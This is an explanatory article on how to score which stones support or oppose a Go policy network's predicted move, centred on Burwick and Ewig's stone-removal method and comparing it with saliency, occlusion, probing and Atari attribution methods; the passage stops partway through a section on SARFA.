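# Which stones support or oppose a Go network's predicted move: relevance scores and removal tests

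## Go positions, move-predicting networks and the question asked

A policy network for the board game Go takes a position as input and gives each point of the board a probability of being the next move, but it gives no reasons. One way to look for reasons is to give each stone on the board a signed number, its relevance score, which measures how much the stone counts for or against one predicted move. Burwick and Ewig did this in *Deep Neural Network Analysis of Go Games: Which Stones Motivate a Move?* (2016), for a network they had trained on expert games. They adapted the idea from image classification, where researchers colour the pixels of a photograph by how strongly each one bears on the network's label (a saliency map). Scores for stones are easier to interpret than scores for pixels, at least for a reader who knows some Go, because each stone is a separate object with a role in the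 rules.

### Stones, chains and capture

Black and White take turns, starting with Black, placing a stone of their own colour on an empty intersection of a grid with 19 lines each way, 361 points in all. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture and remove them. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both players pass. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

Two points are adjacent when a single segment of a grid line joins them, so diagonal neighbours do not count. Stones of one colour connected through adjacent points form a chain, and every empty point adjacent to any of its stones is a liberty of the chain. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the chain and remove all its stones from the board. The ko rule forbids a player from recreating the position that existed on their previous turn. Without it, the two sides could capture and recapture the same stones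 for ever.

Capturing a single stone produces a shape that matters later. Here X is a black stone, O a white one, and the asterisk is the white stone's only liberty:

```
 before              after Black plays *

. . . . .            . . . . .
. . X . .            . . X . .
. X O * .            . X . X .
. . X . .            . . X . .
. . . . .            . . . . .
```

Four stones now surround an empty point. Burwick and Ewig call this the "diamond" and note that players generally regard it as very valuable. The stones touch only diagonally, so they form four separate chains, but White will find it hard to keep them from connecting. Any two neighbours in the diamond share two adjacent points, one outside the shape and one at its centre. If White takes the outer point, Black can fill the centre and join the stones. White usually harasses a diamond by placing a stone that threatens to capture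 one of the four.

Other diagonal or loose links are weaker. A player cuts by occupying a point through which two chains would have joined, so that each chain needs enough liberties of its own. In one of Burwick and Ewig's two worked positions, the predicted move attacks a diamond, and in the other it makes a cut.

### From the board to a probability for each point

Go networks commonly receive the position as a stack of input planes, each a board-sized grid of numbers. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) used 1s to mark the stones of the player to move in one plane and the opponent's stones in another, so an empty point was 0 in both. Another plane marked points where the ko rule barred the player from moving, a restriction that applied in only 2.4% of the moves in their dataset of professional games. They also tried sorting the stones into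 separate planes by number of liberties. They then added a plane for the area just outside the board, because the network pads its input with zeros, which would otherwise look the same as empty points.

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015) gave their network far more input planes in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, while *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) encoded both colours in one plane.

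| Network | Planes | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey, basic version | 3 | own stones; opponent's stones; points closed by ko |
| Clark and Storkey, fuller version | 8 | own and opponent's stones sorted by 1, 2, or 3 and more liberties; ko; the area off the board |
| Maddison and colleagues | 36 | stone colour and empty points; liberties now and after the move; legality; turns since each move; size of capture; ladder captures; rank of the player |
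| Burwick and Ewig | 3 | own stones; opponent's stones; the rim around the board |
| *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* | 2 | −1 for black, 1 for white, 0.5 for a point closed by ko, 0 otherwise; whose turn it is |

These choices affect what "the contribution of a stone" can mean. In the three-plane encodings a stone is a single 1, while in the 36-plane encoding it also affects its neighbours' liberty counts, the capture sizes and the record of recent turns. It might then score highly because the opponent has just played it, whatever its tactical role. Clark and Storkey left previous moves out of their input partly because they feared that the network would learn to play near the last move instead of using the arrangement of the stones.

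A convolutional network processes the planes with filters. Each filter has a small grid of weights, for instance 5 × 5 points, for every input plane. At each point of the board, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The result is a new board-sized plane with large values wherever the local arrangement of stones fits the filter. The next layer applies its own filters to these new planes, so each of its values depends on a larger area of the board. Maddison and colleagues used 5 × 5 filters in the first layer and 3 × 3 filters after it, so a number in the second layer depends on a 7 × 7 patch of the board and a number in the third on a 9 × 9 patch. Clark and Storkey finished with a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on the whole board.

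The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each point. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_m$ is the logit of move $m$, its probability is

$$p_m = \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate moves $k$. Clark and Storkey set the probability of illegal points to zero at test time and rescaled the rest. Every probability is positive and they add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so a logit means something only beside the other logits.

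Because the softmax denominator includes every move's logit, a stone on the far side of the board can affect a move's probability by raising or lowering a rival move's logit, even where the filters are too small for the stone to affect the move's own logit. Suppose a position offered just three moves, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change on the board lowers the middle logit from 1 to 0 and leaves the others alone, the leading move's probability rises to about 0.79, although its own logit has not changed.

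### The early move predictors

Before deep networks, most programs that predicted expert moves matched patterns. A designer collected many small arrangements of stones and trained a model to rank candidate moves by which of these patterns surrounded them. Clark and Storkey report that such systems agreed with strong amateurs on 30 to 41% of moves. The simplest systems used a weighted sum of matched patterns, so anyone could explain a prediction by listing the patterns and their weights. In 2008, a small convolutional network by Sutskever and Nair, whose inputs included the previous moves, reached 34%.

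Clark and Storkey's deeper networks predicted 41.1% and 44.4% of expert moves on two collections of games. Maddison and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, reached 55% with a 12-layer network trained on 27.4 million positions. The expert's move was among the network's ten most probable in 94% of cases. One member of the team, a 6 dan amateur, predicted about 52% of the expert moves on a sample of the same positions. This suggests that a predictor can fall well short of 100% without being poor, because good players often disagree. Without any search, the network beat the older program GNU Go in 97% of games.

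The networks that reached this accuracy replaced the readable pattern list with millions of weights (2.3 million in Maddison and colleagues' best model), and no single weight corresponds to a diamond or a cut. Clark and Storkey had also given a reason to examine individual stones. They expected the function they were fitting to be jagged, because adding or removing one stone can completely change which moves are likely.

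Today's strong networks are built differently. KataGo, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself, first supported transformer models in an official release on 29 July 2026, and its self-play began switching to them on 25 August. In these models, every point of the board can draw directly on every other. A single KataGo network predicts score and territory as well as moves, and handles many board sizes and rule sets.

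### Policy, value and search

"Why did the program play there?" can be a question about several quantities. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, computed two of them with separate networks. According to DeepMind, as quoted in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* (2026), the policy network "selects the next move to play" and the value network "predicts the winner of the game". *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two networks into one with two output branches, or heads. Given a position, one head computes a probability for each move and the other estimates who will win.

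DeepMind's phrase about selecting the move is a simplification, because both programs choose moves through a Monte Carlo tree search rather than just playing the move the policy network rates most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations from the current position before each move. Each simulation follows a line of play to a position that the search has not yet examined. The network then produces move probabilities for that position, which guide later simulations, and a value, which the search uses to update the average result and visit count of every move along the line. After the simulations, the program chooses its move based on the whole tree.

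Maddison and colleagues added search to their policy network and played it against the same network without search. The version with search won 87% of games with 100,000 simulated playouts per move and 68% with 10,000, so the two must have chosen different moves often enough to decide those games. Explaining the policy network's probabilities therefore doesn't fully explain which move an agent with search plays. Husna and Müller (2025) accordingly run KataGo both with and without search in their study of how it solves endgame puzzles.

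A value estimate also needs its own explanation. For example, deleting a large, safe black group would sharply reduce Black's chance of winning, but the best reply to a fight in the opposite corner might stay the same. The group would therefore have a large effect on the value network's estimate and perhaps almost none on the policy network's prediction in that corner.

The meaning of a policy network's probability depends on what the network learned from. Clark and Storkey's network predicts where a human expert would play. Maddison and colleagues could set the rank of the player they wanted to imitate, and the network played better at the 9 dan setting than at 1 dan, so its probabilities for the same board depend on whose move it is predicting. Self-play systems have a different target. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, describes a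 policy trained to match the share of visits each move received in a search. Such a policy learns some of the results of search, but it still computes its answer in one pass through the network, and a relevance score for the policy has to explain that pass.

### The question, stated exactly

Given a position with $n$ stones, a policy network and a legal move $m$, usually the move with the highest probability, the task is to give each stone $i$ a signed number $r_i$ for that move and sort the stones by it. A stone is supporting if $r_i$ is positive and opposing if it is negative. If $r_i$ is near zero, the stone makes little difference under the method in use.

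The relevance scores apply only to this position and this move. The same stones get new scores for the network's second choice, and a stone that supports one move may well oppose the other. The scores also don't measure whether the move is good. A network can predict a blunder, and identifying the stones behind that prediction is just as valid. Burwick and Ewig borrow the word "motivation" from human players but use it only for what their measure captures.

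A ranking can look sensible to a strong player and still misdescribe the network. High scores on a diamond next to an attacking move would agree with Go theory, but the network might have predicted the move from other stones that tend to accompany diamonds in expert games. Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the network computes, and it has to be tested separately.

### Removing stones, or working backwards

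The direct way to score a stone is a removal test, which deletes the stone from the input, runs the network again, and compares the move's new output with the old one. If the probability of the move falls, the stone was supporting it; if it rises, the stone was opposing it. Burwick and Ewig's score is of this kind. Testing single stones takes little computing time. Maddison and colleagues' network evaluated 128 positions in 0.15 seconds on the hardware of its day, enough for the original position and one copy for each missing stone on a board with 127 stones. Testing all pairs of those stones would require 8,001 more boards and take about nine seconds, but the number of larger sets soon becomes too great to test. A harder problem is that the altered board may be a position that no real game would produce and that the network has never trained on.

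The alternative to removing stones is to compute a backward score, which leaves the board unchanged. The method starts from the network's output for the chosen move and passes a quantity back through the layers until each entry of the input planes has a share of it. Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use different rules to do this. One backward pass scores every stone and every empty point, because the zeros in the planes are also inputs. What the shares mean depends on the rule used. Because no stone is removed, a backward score does not by itself measure what would happen if one were.

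## Removing one stone at a time

Burwick and Ewig tried their removal test on a policy network of modest size. They took its layout from Clark and Storkey, who had used a network with the same layer sizes for quick experiments alongside their larger ones.

### The network

The network has three input planes, four convolutional hidden layers and a fully connected output layer. The first hidden layer has 48 filters, each covering 7 × 7 points, and the other three have 32 filters each, covering 5 × 5. Padding keeps every hidden plane the same size as the board. Each number in the second hidden layer depends on an 11 × 11 patch of the board, and each number in the fourth depends on a 19 × 19 patch, which covers the whole board only if it is centred on the board's middle point. Each of the output layer's 361 outputs, one per point, depends on the whole board because it has a separate weight for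 each of the 11,552 numbers in the fourth hidden layer. The output layer therefore has about 4.2 million weights, compared with fewer than 100,000 in the four hidden layers combined.

Burwick and Ewig used 83,581 expert games, with 17,297,161 moves, from the GoGoD collection. They trained on 88% of the moves, used 4% for validation and kept 8%, nearly 1.4 million, for testing. The network ranked the expert's move first in 35% of test cases, among its first three choices in 55% and among its first five in 64%. This is about what one would expect of the design, since Clark and Storkey's network with the same layer sizes ranked the expert's move first in 33.45% of cases without their refinements to the input and the training, and in 36.77% with all of them, on a slightly smaller version of the collection.

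Burwick and Ewig's planes leave out liberties, ko and the order of play. The omissions probably reduce accuracy somewhat, but they make removal easy, because each stone is a single entry with the value 1 and changing it to 0 deletes the stone completely. In Clark and Storkey's fuller encoding, deleting a stone can change the number of liberties of the chains beside it, and the tester must then move those chains to other planes. Without the order of play, a stone's score can depend only on where the stones are. The order can greatly affect the accuracy of a network that receives it. Clark and Storkey report that the accuracy of one of Sutskever and Nair's early networks dropped from 34.6% to 21.8% without the previous moves as input.

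### The score and its cost

To score the stones for a chosen move $m$, Burwick and Ewig's method goes through the board one stone at a time:

1. Run the network on the full position and note the probability of $m$.
2. Change one stone's entry from 1 to 0 and leave the rest of the input alone.
3. Run the network again and note the new probability of $m$.
4. Subtract the new probability from the old one. The result is the stone's score.
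5. Put the stone back and go on to the next.

They call the score prediction-relevance. For stone $i$ it is

$$\rho_{\text{pred}}(i) = p_m(\text{all stones}) - p_m(\text{all stones except } i)$$

If the network gives a move a probability of 0.40, but only 0.15 when a certain stone is removed, that stone scores +0.25 and supports the move. A stone whose removal raises the probability to 0.46 scores −0.06 and opposes it. No stone can score more than +0.40 for this move, since a probability cannot fall below zero. The significance of a score therefore depends on the move's original probability. A score of +0.05 is half of an original probability of 0.10, but only a small part of 0.90. Burwick and Ewig display the scores as colours behind the stones, red for positive and blue for negative, with stronger colour for larger scores.

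A board with 150 stones needs 151 runs, one for the full position and one with each stone removed. At the speed of Maddison and colleagues' network, these runs take about a fifth of a second in total. Many positions have fewer stones. The mid-game positions in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), which come from games between strong amateurs, have about 296 legal points each. Since the board has 361 points, that leaves roughly 65 stones, so about 66 runs would be enough.

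Each run also returns the probability of every other move, so the same 151 runs score every stone for every legal move. Comparing the network's first choice with its second needs no extra runs.

### Forerunners in image classification

Burwick and Ewig say they were inspired by saliency maps, particularly those in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). Such a map uses the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass per class gives the derivatives for the whole image. Simonyan and colleagues kept the size of each derivative but dropped its sign. They also used the raw class score, equivalent to a logit, instead of the softmax probability. In describing a related experiment, they explained that they made this choice because a class's probability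 can be raised just by lowering the scores of the others.

Prediction-relevance differs on all of these points. It deletes a stone rather than measuring the effect of a slight change, and it keeps the sign of the effect. It also uses the move's probability, so a stone's score can come from its effect on rival moves.

In practice, the method is closer to the occlusion test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which Burwick and Ewig cite for a different technique. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed at each position. The removal test in Go is tidier because it deletes exactly one stone, whereas a grey square may cover parts of several objects. It leaves an empty point, which is ordinary on a Go board, although the whole position may be one that no game would reach.

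### What a hidden unit responds to

Before applying the subtraction to moves, Burwick and Ewig applied it inside the network. A hidden unit is one number in one of the hidden planes, in other words the response of a particular filter at a particular point of the board. If $y$ is the unit's response, the feature-relevance of stone $i$ is

$$\rho_{\text{feat}}(i) = y(\text{all stones}) - y(\text{all stones except } i)$$

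The procedure is otherwise the same, except that stones outside the unit's patch of the board must score exactly zero and need no run.

Burwick and Ewig's example is a filter from the second hidden layer, chosen because it was particularly easy to interpret. Using a technique from Zeiler and Fergus, they first collected the nine test inputs that produced its strongest responses. These inputs alone did not show what the filter had learned, since an 11 × 11 patch of a real game contains many stones besides the ones that matter to the filter. When they applied feature-relevance, only four white stones came out dark red, and these formed a diamond, the shape a player gets by capturing a single stone. All the other stones were light red or blue. Burwick and Ewig concluded that the filter encodes a white diamond.

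In most of the nine positions, the next move was an attack on the diamond. A natural hypothesis is that the network detects the diamond and therefore predicts the attack. Burwick and Ewig computed the prediction-relevance of every stone on the full board for two of the nine positions, one with the attack and one without.

### Two positions, each with a white diamond

In both positions Black is to move, the diamond filter responds strongly, and the network's first choice is the move the expert played.

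In position A that move attacks the diamond. The scores fit the natural explanation, because the diamond's stones support the move, though not all equally. Burwick and Ewig mark three stones as the darkest red on the board, so at least one of the diamond's four must have counted for less. White stones on the left side have negative scores, which Burwick and Ewig attribute to an urgent situation there that competes with the attack.

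In position B, Black could also attack the diamond in the usual way, at a point Burwick and Ewig mark. But the network and the expert both choose another point nearby, where a black stone cuts a possible connection between the diamond and a white stone below it. This time four stones are the darkest red. According to Burwick and Ewig, the relevant shape for this move is a different one, not the diamond. Some nearby stones oppose the cut.

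Position B is more informative than position A. In A, the predicted move is right beside the diamond, so a much cruder method, colouring the stones nearest the move, would have produced a similar picture. That method would probably have picked out the diamond in B as well, since the cut is made next to it. Prediction-relevance picked out other stones in B, although the hidden unit was responding to the diamond in both positions.

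### Detected, but not used for the move

A strong response from the diamond filter shows that the second layer has detected the shape, but the effect on the predicted move depends on later weights. In the output layer, each move has its own set of 11,552 weights, so the same hidden values can raise one move's logit and leave another's unchanged. Even an accurate list of the patterns a network detects therefore does not explain any particular prediction.

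There are two possible explanations for Position B. The other stones around the diamond might have led the third and fourth layers to cancel the diamond filter's response, in which case the diamond affected no move. Or the response might have raised the logit of the attacking move as usual, while something else raised the logit of the cut even further. The network would then have used the diamond, but for a move that ranked below the cut. The opposing stones fit this second explanation if they give Black a reason to play elsewhere. Burwick and Ewig discuss only the scores for the cut, which aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. The effect of the diamond's stones on the attacking move would help, and it can be read from the runs they had already made.

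The low scores may also understate how much the diamond as a whole mattered to the cut, because stones that back each other up can each look unimportant when removed one at a time.

Zeiler and Fergus had found the same kind of mismatch in photographs. As they moved their grey square, they recorded both the activity of the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class, much as Burwick and Ewig did with feature-relevance and prediction-relevance. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In a picture of people and a dog, the strongest feature responded to the faces, but the classification depended on the dog.

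Studies of other board games give further reasons to distinguish between detecting a pattern and using it. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read from each hidden layer whether a given pattern was on the board. They did not take a successful probe as proof that the agent used the pattern, so they also built boards on which the agent would lose unless it made the reply the pattern called for. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all the patterns that help a player connect. They note, however, that they did not check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a given board led the agent to fail to use it there. Burwick and Ewig do make their comparison board by board, but for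 only one filter.

*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) compares how well probes can read a concept from the value network of the chess program Stockfish with how much that concept matters to the program's play. Probes could tell almost equally well whether only one side had a pair of bishops and whether only one side had a pair of knights. The researchers retrained the network without positions of one kind or the other, then had the resulting programs, search included, play against the normal version. The program trained without bishop-pair advantages lost 21.7 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and the one trained without knight-pair advantages lost 10.0. Across six such concepts, the accuracy of a simple linear probe had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss in strength, so probe accuracy is some guide to a concept's importance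 but is not reliable for a single case.

The mismatch can also go the other way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but swapping those parts for others no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, similar swaps changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

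The usual remedy, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends, is to selectively remove or change the information itself and check whether later computations change as expected. Burwick and Ewig intervened one step earlier, by removing stones. Deleting a white stone from the diamond weakens the diamond filter's response, but it may also change the responses of all the other filters that cover that point. To learn what the diamond filter contributes to the cut in position B, one would leave every stone in place, set that filter's response to zero and run the remaining layers again.

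### How far the evidence reaches

Burwick and Ewig picked their examples by hand. They chose the filter because it was easy to understand, then took two of its nine strongest responses, both from positions that the network had predicted correctly. They show no wrong predictions, which a player would probably be most curious about, although the network's first choice differed from the expert's in 65% of test cases. They also report no numerical score for any stone, no probability for either move, and no count of how often diamond stones support an attack on a diamond.

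Such a count could have used a thousand test positions in which the diamond filter responds strongly. One would separate the positions where the network predicts an attack from those where it doesn't, then compare the scores of the diamond stones in the two groups. At 66 runs per position and the speed of Maddison and colleagues' network, this would have taken less than a minute and a half of computing.

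The work also does not compare its method with any other, including the gradients that inspired it. A saliency map, which needs only one backward pass, might have ranked the stones in these two positions in much the same order.

The network was also weak for its time. Maddison and colleagues had already reached 55% accuracy with a different set of expert games, and *Learning to Play* gives 57% for AlphaGo's supervised policy network. A better predictor might rely on other stones, particularly in positions that depend on ko or liberties, which Burwick and Ewig's input planes do not show directly. The closest current equivalent is KataGo's human-imitation network, which *Matilda* (2026) uses to predict the move that a player of a given rank or era would make. Researchers could use that network to test whether the same stones support a beginner's move and a professional's.

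A program that searches may not play its policy network's first choice, even when the network is strong. In 74.0% of the mid-game positions in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, the first choice of KataGo's policy network matched the move KataGo chose after searching. In the other 26%, the stones that support the network's first choice support a move that KataGo did not choose.

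Burwick and Ewig define "motivation" narrowly, so the claim that the diamond motivates the attack in position A only restates the scores. They also present their method as a way to uncover aspects of the expert's reasons for a move, but the paper doesn't test this. A network can predict the expert's move from stones that the expert never considered. To test the claim, someone would have to ask players which stones they had in mind and compare their answers with the ranking.

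## What positive and negative scores mean

Burwick and Ewig interpret a positive score as part of the motivation for a move, and a negative score as a sign that something else on the board competes with it. Prediction-relevance measures only a change in the move's probability, which can come from the move, its rivals or both. The sign of a stone's score can therefore depend on which network output the tester records.

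### The move's own logit and its rivals

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula goes some way towards separating these causes. For a move $a$,

$$\log p_a = z_a - \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

where $z_a$ is the move's logit and the sum runs over all candidate moves. Let $\Delta$ stand for a quantity's value with the stone minus its value without it, as in prediction-relevance. Then

$$\Delta \log p_a = \Delta z_a - \Delta \log Z$$

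Here $\Delta z_a$ is the stone's effect on the move's own logit. The other term mixes two things, because $Z$ contains the move's own contribution as well as those of its rivals. The odds of the move, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, give a cleaner split. If $R_a = \log \sum_{k \neq a} e^{z_k}$ is the combined strength of the rivals, then

$$\log \frac{p_a}{1 - p_a} = z_a - R_a$$

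and the stone changes the log-odds by $\Delta z_a - \Delta R_a$. Log-odds rise and fall with probability, so a stone supports a move exactly when it raises the move's own logit by more than it raises the combined strength of the rivals.

This example again uses a position with three moves, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0. Move $a$ attacks a weak white stone, move $b$ defends a black group on the other side of the board, and move $c$ is unrelated to either. The probability of $a$ is 0.665. The table shows the effect of removing each of four stones.

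| Stone | Its part in the position | Logits of a, b, c without it | Probability of a without it | Prediction-relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the white stone that a attacks | 1, 1, 0 | 0.422 | +0.243 |
| 2 | a white stone threatening the black group | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | −0.122 |
| 3 | a stone that raises all three moves equally | 1, 0, −1 | 0.665 | 0 |
| 4 | a black stone that helps to protect the group | 2, 2, 0 | 0.468 | +0.197 |

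Stone 4 scores almost as highly as the stone under attack, although removing it leaves the attack's logit at 2. Without stone 4, Black needs to defend the group, and some of the attack's probability moves to the defence.

A Go player might well count stone 4 as a reason for the attack, because the group is safe for the moment and Black is free to attack. Stone 4 would be irrelevant to someone asking what makes this particular point attractive. Prediction-relevance gives a positive score for both kinds of support and does not distinguish between them.

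### Negative scores and urgent moves elsewhere

Burwick and Ewig explain that without the white stones that oppose the attack on the diamond, Black has less need to play on the left, so the attack becomes more probable. Stone 2 illustrates this explanation.

A negative score can also have a local cause. Suppose a fifth stone, a black one, already hems in the weak white stone and makes the attack less necessary. Removing it raises the attack's logit from 2 to 3 and its probability from 0.665 to 0.844. The fifth stone therefore scores −0.179 and appears in blue, like stone 2, but it doesn't make anything elsewhere on the board more urgent.

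A stone's distance from the move doesn't settle which explanation applies, because the output layer is fully connected and a stone on the far left can directly lower the logit of a move on the right. Moves on the left can also lose probability under either explanation when the stone is removed, since a rise in the attack's own logit lowers the probability of every other move by the same proportion, wherever it is.

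The ratio of two moves' probabilities is more informative, because all other moves cancel out of it:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_c} = e^{z_a - z_c}$$

Removing stone 2 leaves the attack at 7.4 times as probable as the unrelated move $c$, but lowers the defence from 2.7 times as probable as $c$ to equally probable. Removing the fifth stone raises the attack from 7.4 to 20.1 times as probable as $c$ and leaves the defence at 2.7 times.

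On a real board, with hundreds of legal moves, one could compute the change in every move's log-probability after a removal and subtract the median change. If most moves have nothing to do with the stone, the median is the shift that occurs only because the probabilities must sum to one. Burwick and Ewig's explanation would hold for a stone on the left if, after the subtraction, the attack showed almost no change and a few moves on the left showed a clear drop. It would fail if the attack itself still changed clearly. The existing runs are enough for this test.

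Burwick and Ewig report only the effect on the predicted move, so their explanation is plausible but untested. They give the same explanation for the opposing stones near the cut in their other position. It is harder to accept there without a test, because a nearby stone could easily make the cut itself less attractive.

### Which output to record

The same removals give different scores if the tester records something other than probability. The table covers six choices for the four stones.

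| Stone | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds | Logit of a | Logit of a, less the median change | Logit of a minus logit of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, under attack | +0.243 | +0.454 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2, threatens the group | −0.122 | −0.168 | −0.620 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3, raises all moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, protects the group | +0.197 | +0.351 | +0.814 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

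Scores measured in probability, log-probability or log-odds differ in size but always have the same sign. They also rank the stones of one position in the same order for a given move, because all three increase with the probability and the starting probability is the same for every stone.

The sizes of the scores matter when comparing different moves or positions. Suppose removing a stone lowers a move's logit from 6 to 5, while its rivals' logits stay at 1 and 0. The move's probability falls from 0.991 to 0.976, so the stone scores only +0.015, compared with +0.243 for the same logit change in the original example. For an unlikely move with a starting logit of −3, the score would be +0.008. Log-probability corrects for the effect of the starting logit with unlikely moves (+0.99) but not with near-certain ones (+0.016), while log-odds give +1 in every case.

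Scoring the move's own logit excludes the rival moves and gives stones 2 and 4 a score of zero. But it gives stone 3 as much credit as the stone under attack, even though removing stone 3 changes no move's probability. Training a policy network controls only the differences between logits. Two networks could therefore make identical predictions in every position and still give different logit scores, if one of them adds the same amount to all its logits whenever stone 3 is present.

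The own-logit score and the probability score can even have opposite signs. Suppose Black can attack a weak white stone at either of two points, moves $a$ and $b$ in the three-move example, and removing the stone lowers the logit of $a$ by 1 and that of $b$ by 3. The stone's score for $a$ is then +1 in logits but −0.04 in probability, because the stone makes both attacks better but improves $b$ more.

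Subtracting the median change removes the shift common to all logits, and a single strong rival move has little effect on the median. This method fails if the stone affects most of the board, as removing a stone from a very large group might.

The difference between the logits of $a$ and $b$ is useful for the narrower question of why the network prefers $a$ to $b$. This difference equals the logarithm of $p_a/p_b$, so it doesn't change if a constant is added to every logit or if a third move's logit changes. When $a$ is compared with the defence $b$, stones 1 and 4 both score +1, and removing either leaves the two moves tied. Only stone 1 has a nonzero score when $a$ is compared with the unrelated move $c$. Contrastive forms of LRP make a similar comparison with a backward pass.

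These alternatives apply to policy networks. When an agent instead estimates the value of each move, adding a constant to all its outputs changes their meaning, because they are predictions of reward. If removing a stone lowers all of them, the predicted result is worse whichever move the agent plays.

### Scores for the agent's state, not its move

Two methods designed for video games give results that differ sharply from prediction-relevance. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region of the screen and record half the sum of the squared changes in all the policy's logits:

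$$S_\pi = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (z_k - z'_k)^2$$

where $z'_k$ is the logit of action $k$ with the region blurred. They use logits because these gave sharper pictures than probabilities. A similar score, half the squared change in the estimated value of the position, shows what matters to the agent's value estimate.

Squaring removes the sign, and summing over all actions makes the score no longer specific to the chosen one. In the three-move example, stones 1, 2 and 4 all score 0.5, while stone 3, which changes no probability, gets the highest score, 1.5. Stone 3 would score zero if the same formula used probabilities.

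Such a map can still reveal how an agent plays. Greydanus and colleagues examined an agent that beat the built-in opponent in the tennis game Pong over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the agent's policy depended on little besides the position of its own paddle. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed routine that worked only because this opponent always behaved the same way. They also found that the policy and the value estimate generally depended on very different parts of the screen, which is another reason to treat the two separately.

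A test in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) shows the effect of failing to single out one action. Huber and colleagues replaced an agent's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that reflects what the agent learned should change a lot. The maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' formula changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer influences the decision most directly. The maps changed far more when Huber and colleagues kept the blurring but measured only the chosen action.

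Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, do measure one action and keep the sign. They cover an object on the screen with the background colour and compute

$$w = Q(s, a) - Q(s_o, a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$, the Q-value, is the reward the agent expects in the long run if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $s_o$ is the state without the object. They call an object with positive $w$ "good" and one with negative $w$ "bad".

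A negative sign has a different meaning here. In the maze game Ms. Pacman, a ghost approaching from the left may lower the expected reward of every direction, including right, so it counts as a bad object for moving right. But it is also the reason for moving right, because it lowers the value of going left even more. In Go, a strong enemy stone could likewise reduce the value of every reply and still make one reply necessary. If the logits in the three-move example were Q-values, $w$ would be +1 for stones 1 and 3 and zero for the other two.

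Iyer and colleagues tested their maps on 40 participants from the University of Pittsburgh. Participants judged whether a map belonged to a video clip they had just seen and were correct 61.0% of the time. When predicting Pacman's next move, those who saw maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The maps helped in some situations. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pacman to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards a line of dots.

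### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), a method designed to exclude pieces that affect the agent's situation but have little to do with the chosen move. SARFA removes one piece at a time and combines two measurements.

Their main example is a chess position in which White traps Black's rook and queen by moving a bishop to b6, where a white knight protects it. Removing the white queen lowers the value of nearly every white move by about the same amount, so Iyer and colleagues' formula marks the white queen as important although that queen plays no part in the trap. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive. On their project page, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), Puri and colleagues explain that the relative value of the move to b6 then falls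 only because the alternative has improved. In the three-move example, the white queen resembles stone 3 and the pawn resembles stone 4.

The measure of specificity is meant to exclude pieces like the queen. It turns the Q-values into a softmax distribution and takes the change in the share of the chosen move $\hat a$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

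where $s'$ is the position without the piece. The sum includes only moves that are legal in both positions, so a point that becomes playable after a removal does not count. Apart from that detail, putting a policy network's logits in place of the Q-values makes $\Delta p$ identical to prediction-relevance.

The measure of relevance is meant to exclude pieces like the pawn. It leaves out the chosen move, forms a softmax distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$ over the remaining moves, and asks how much the removal rearranges them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the distributions before and after are the same, and grows as they move apart:

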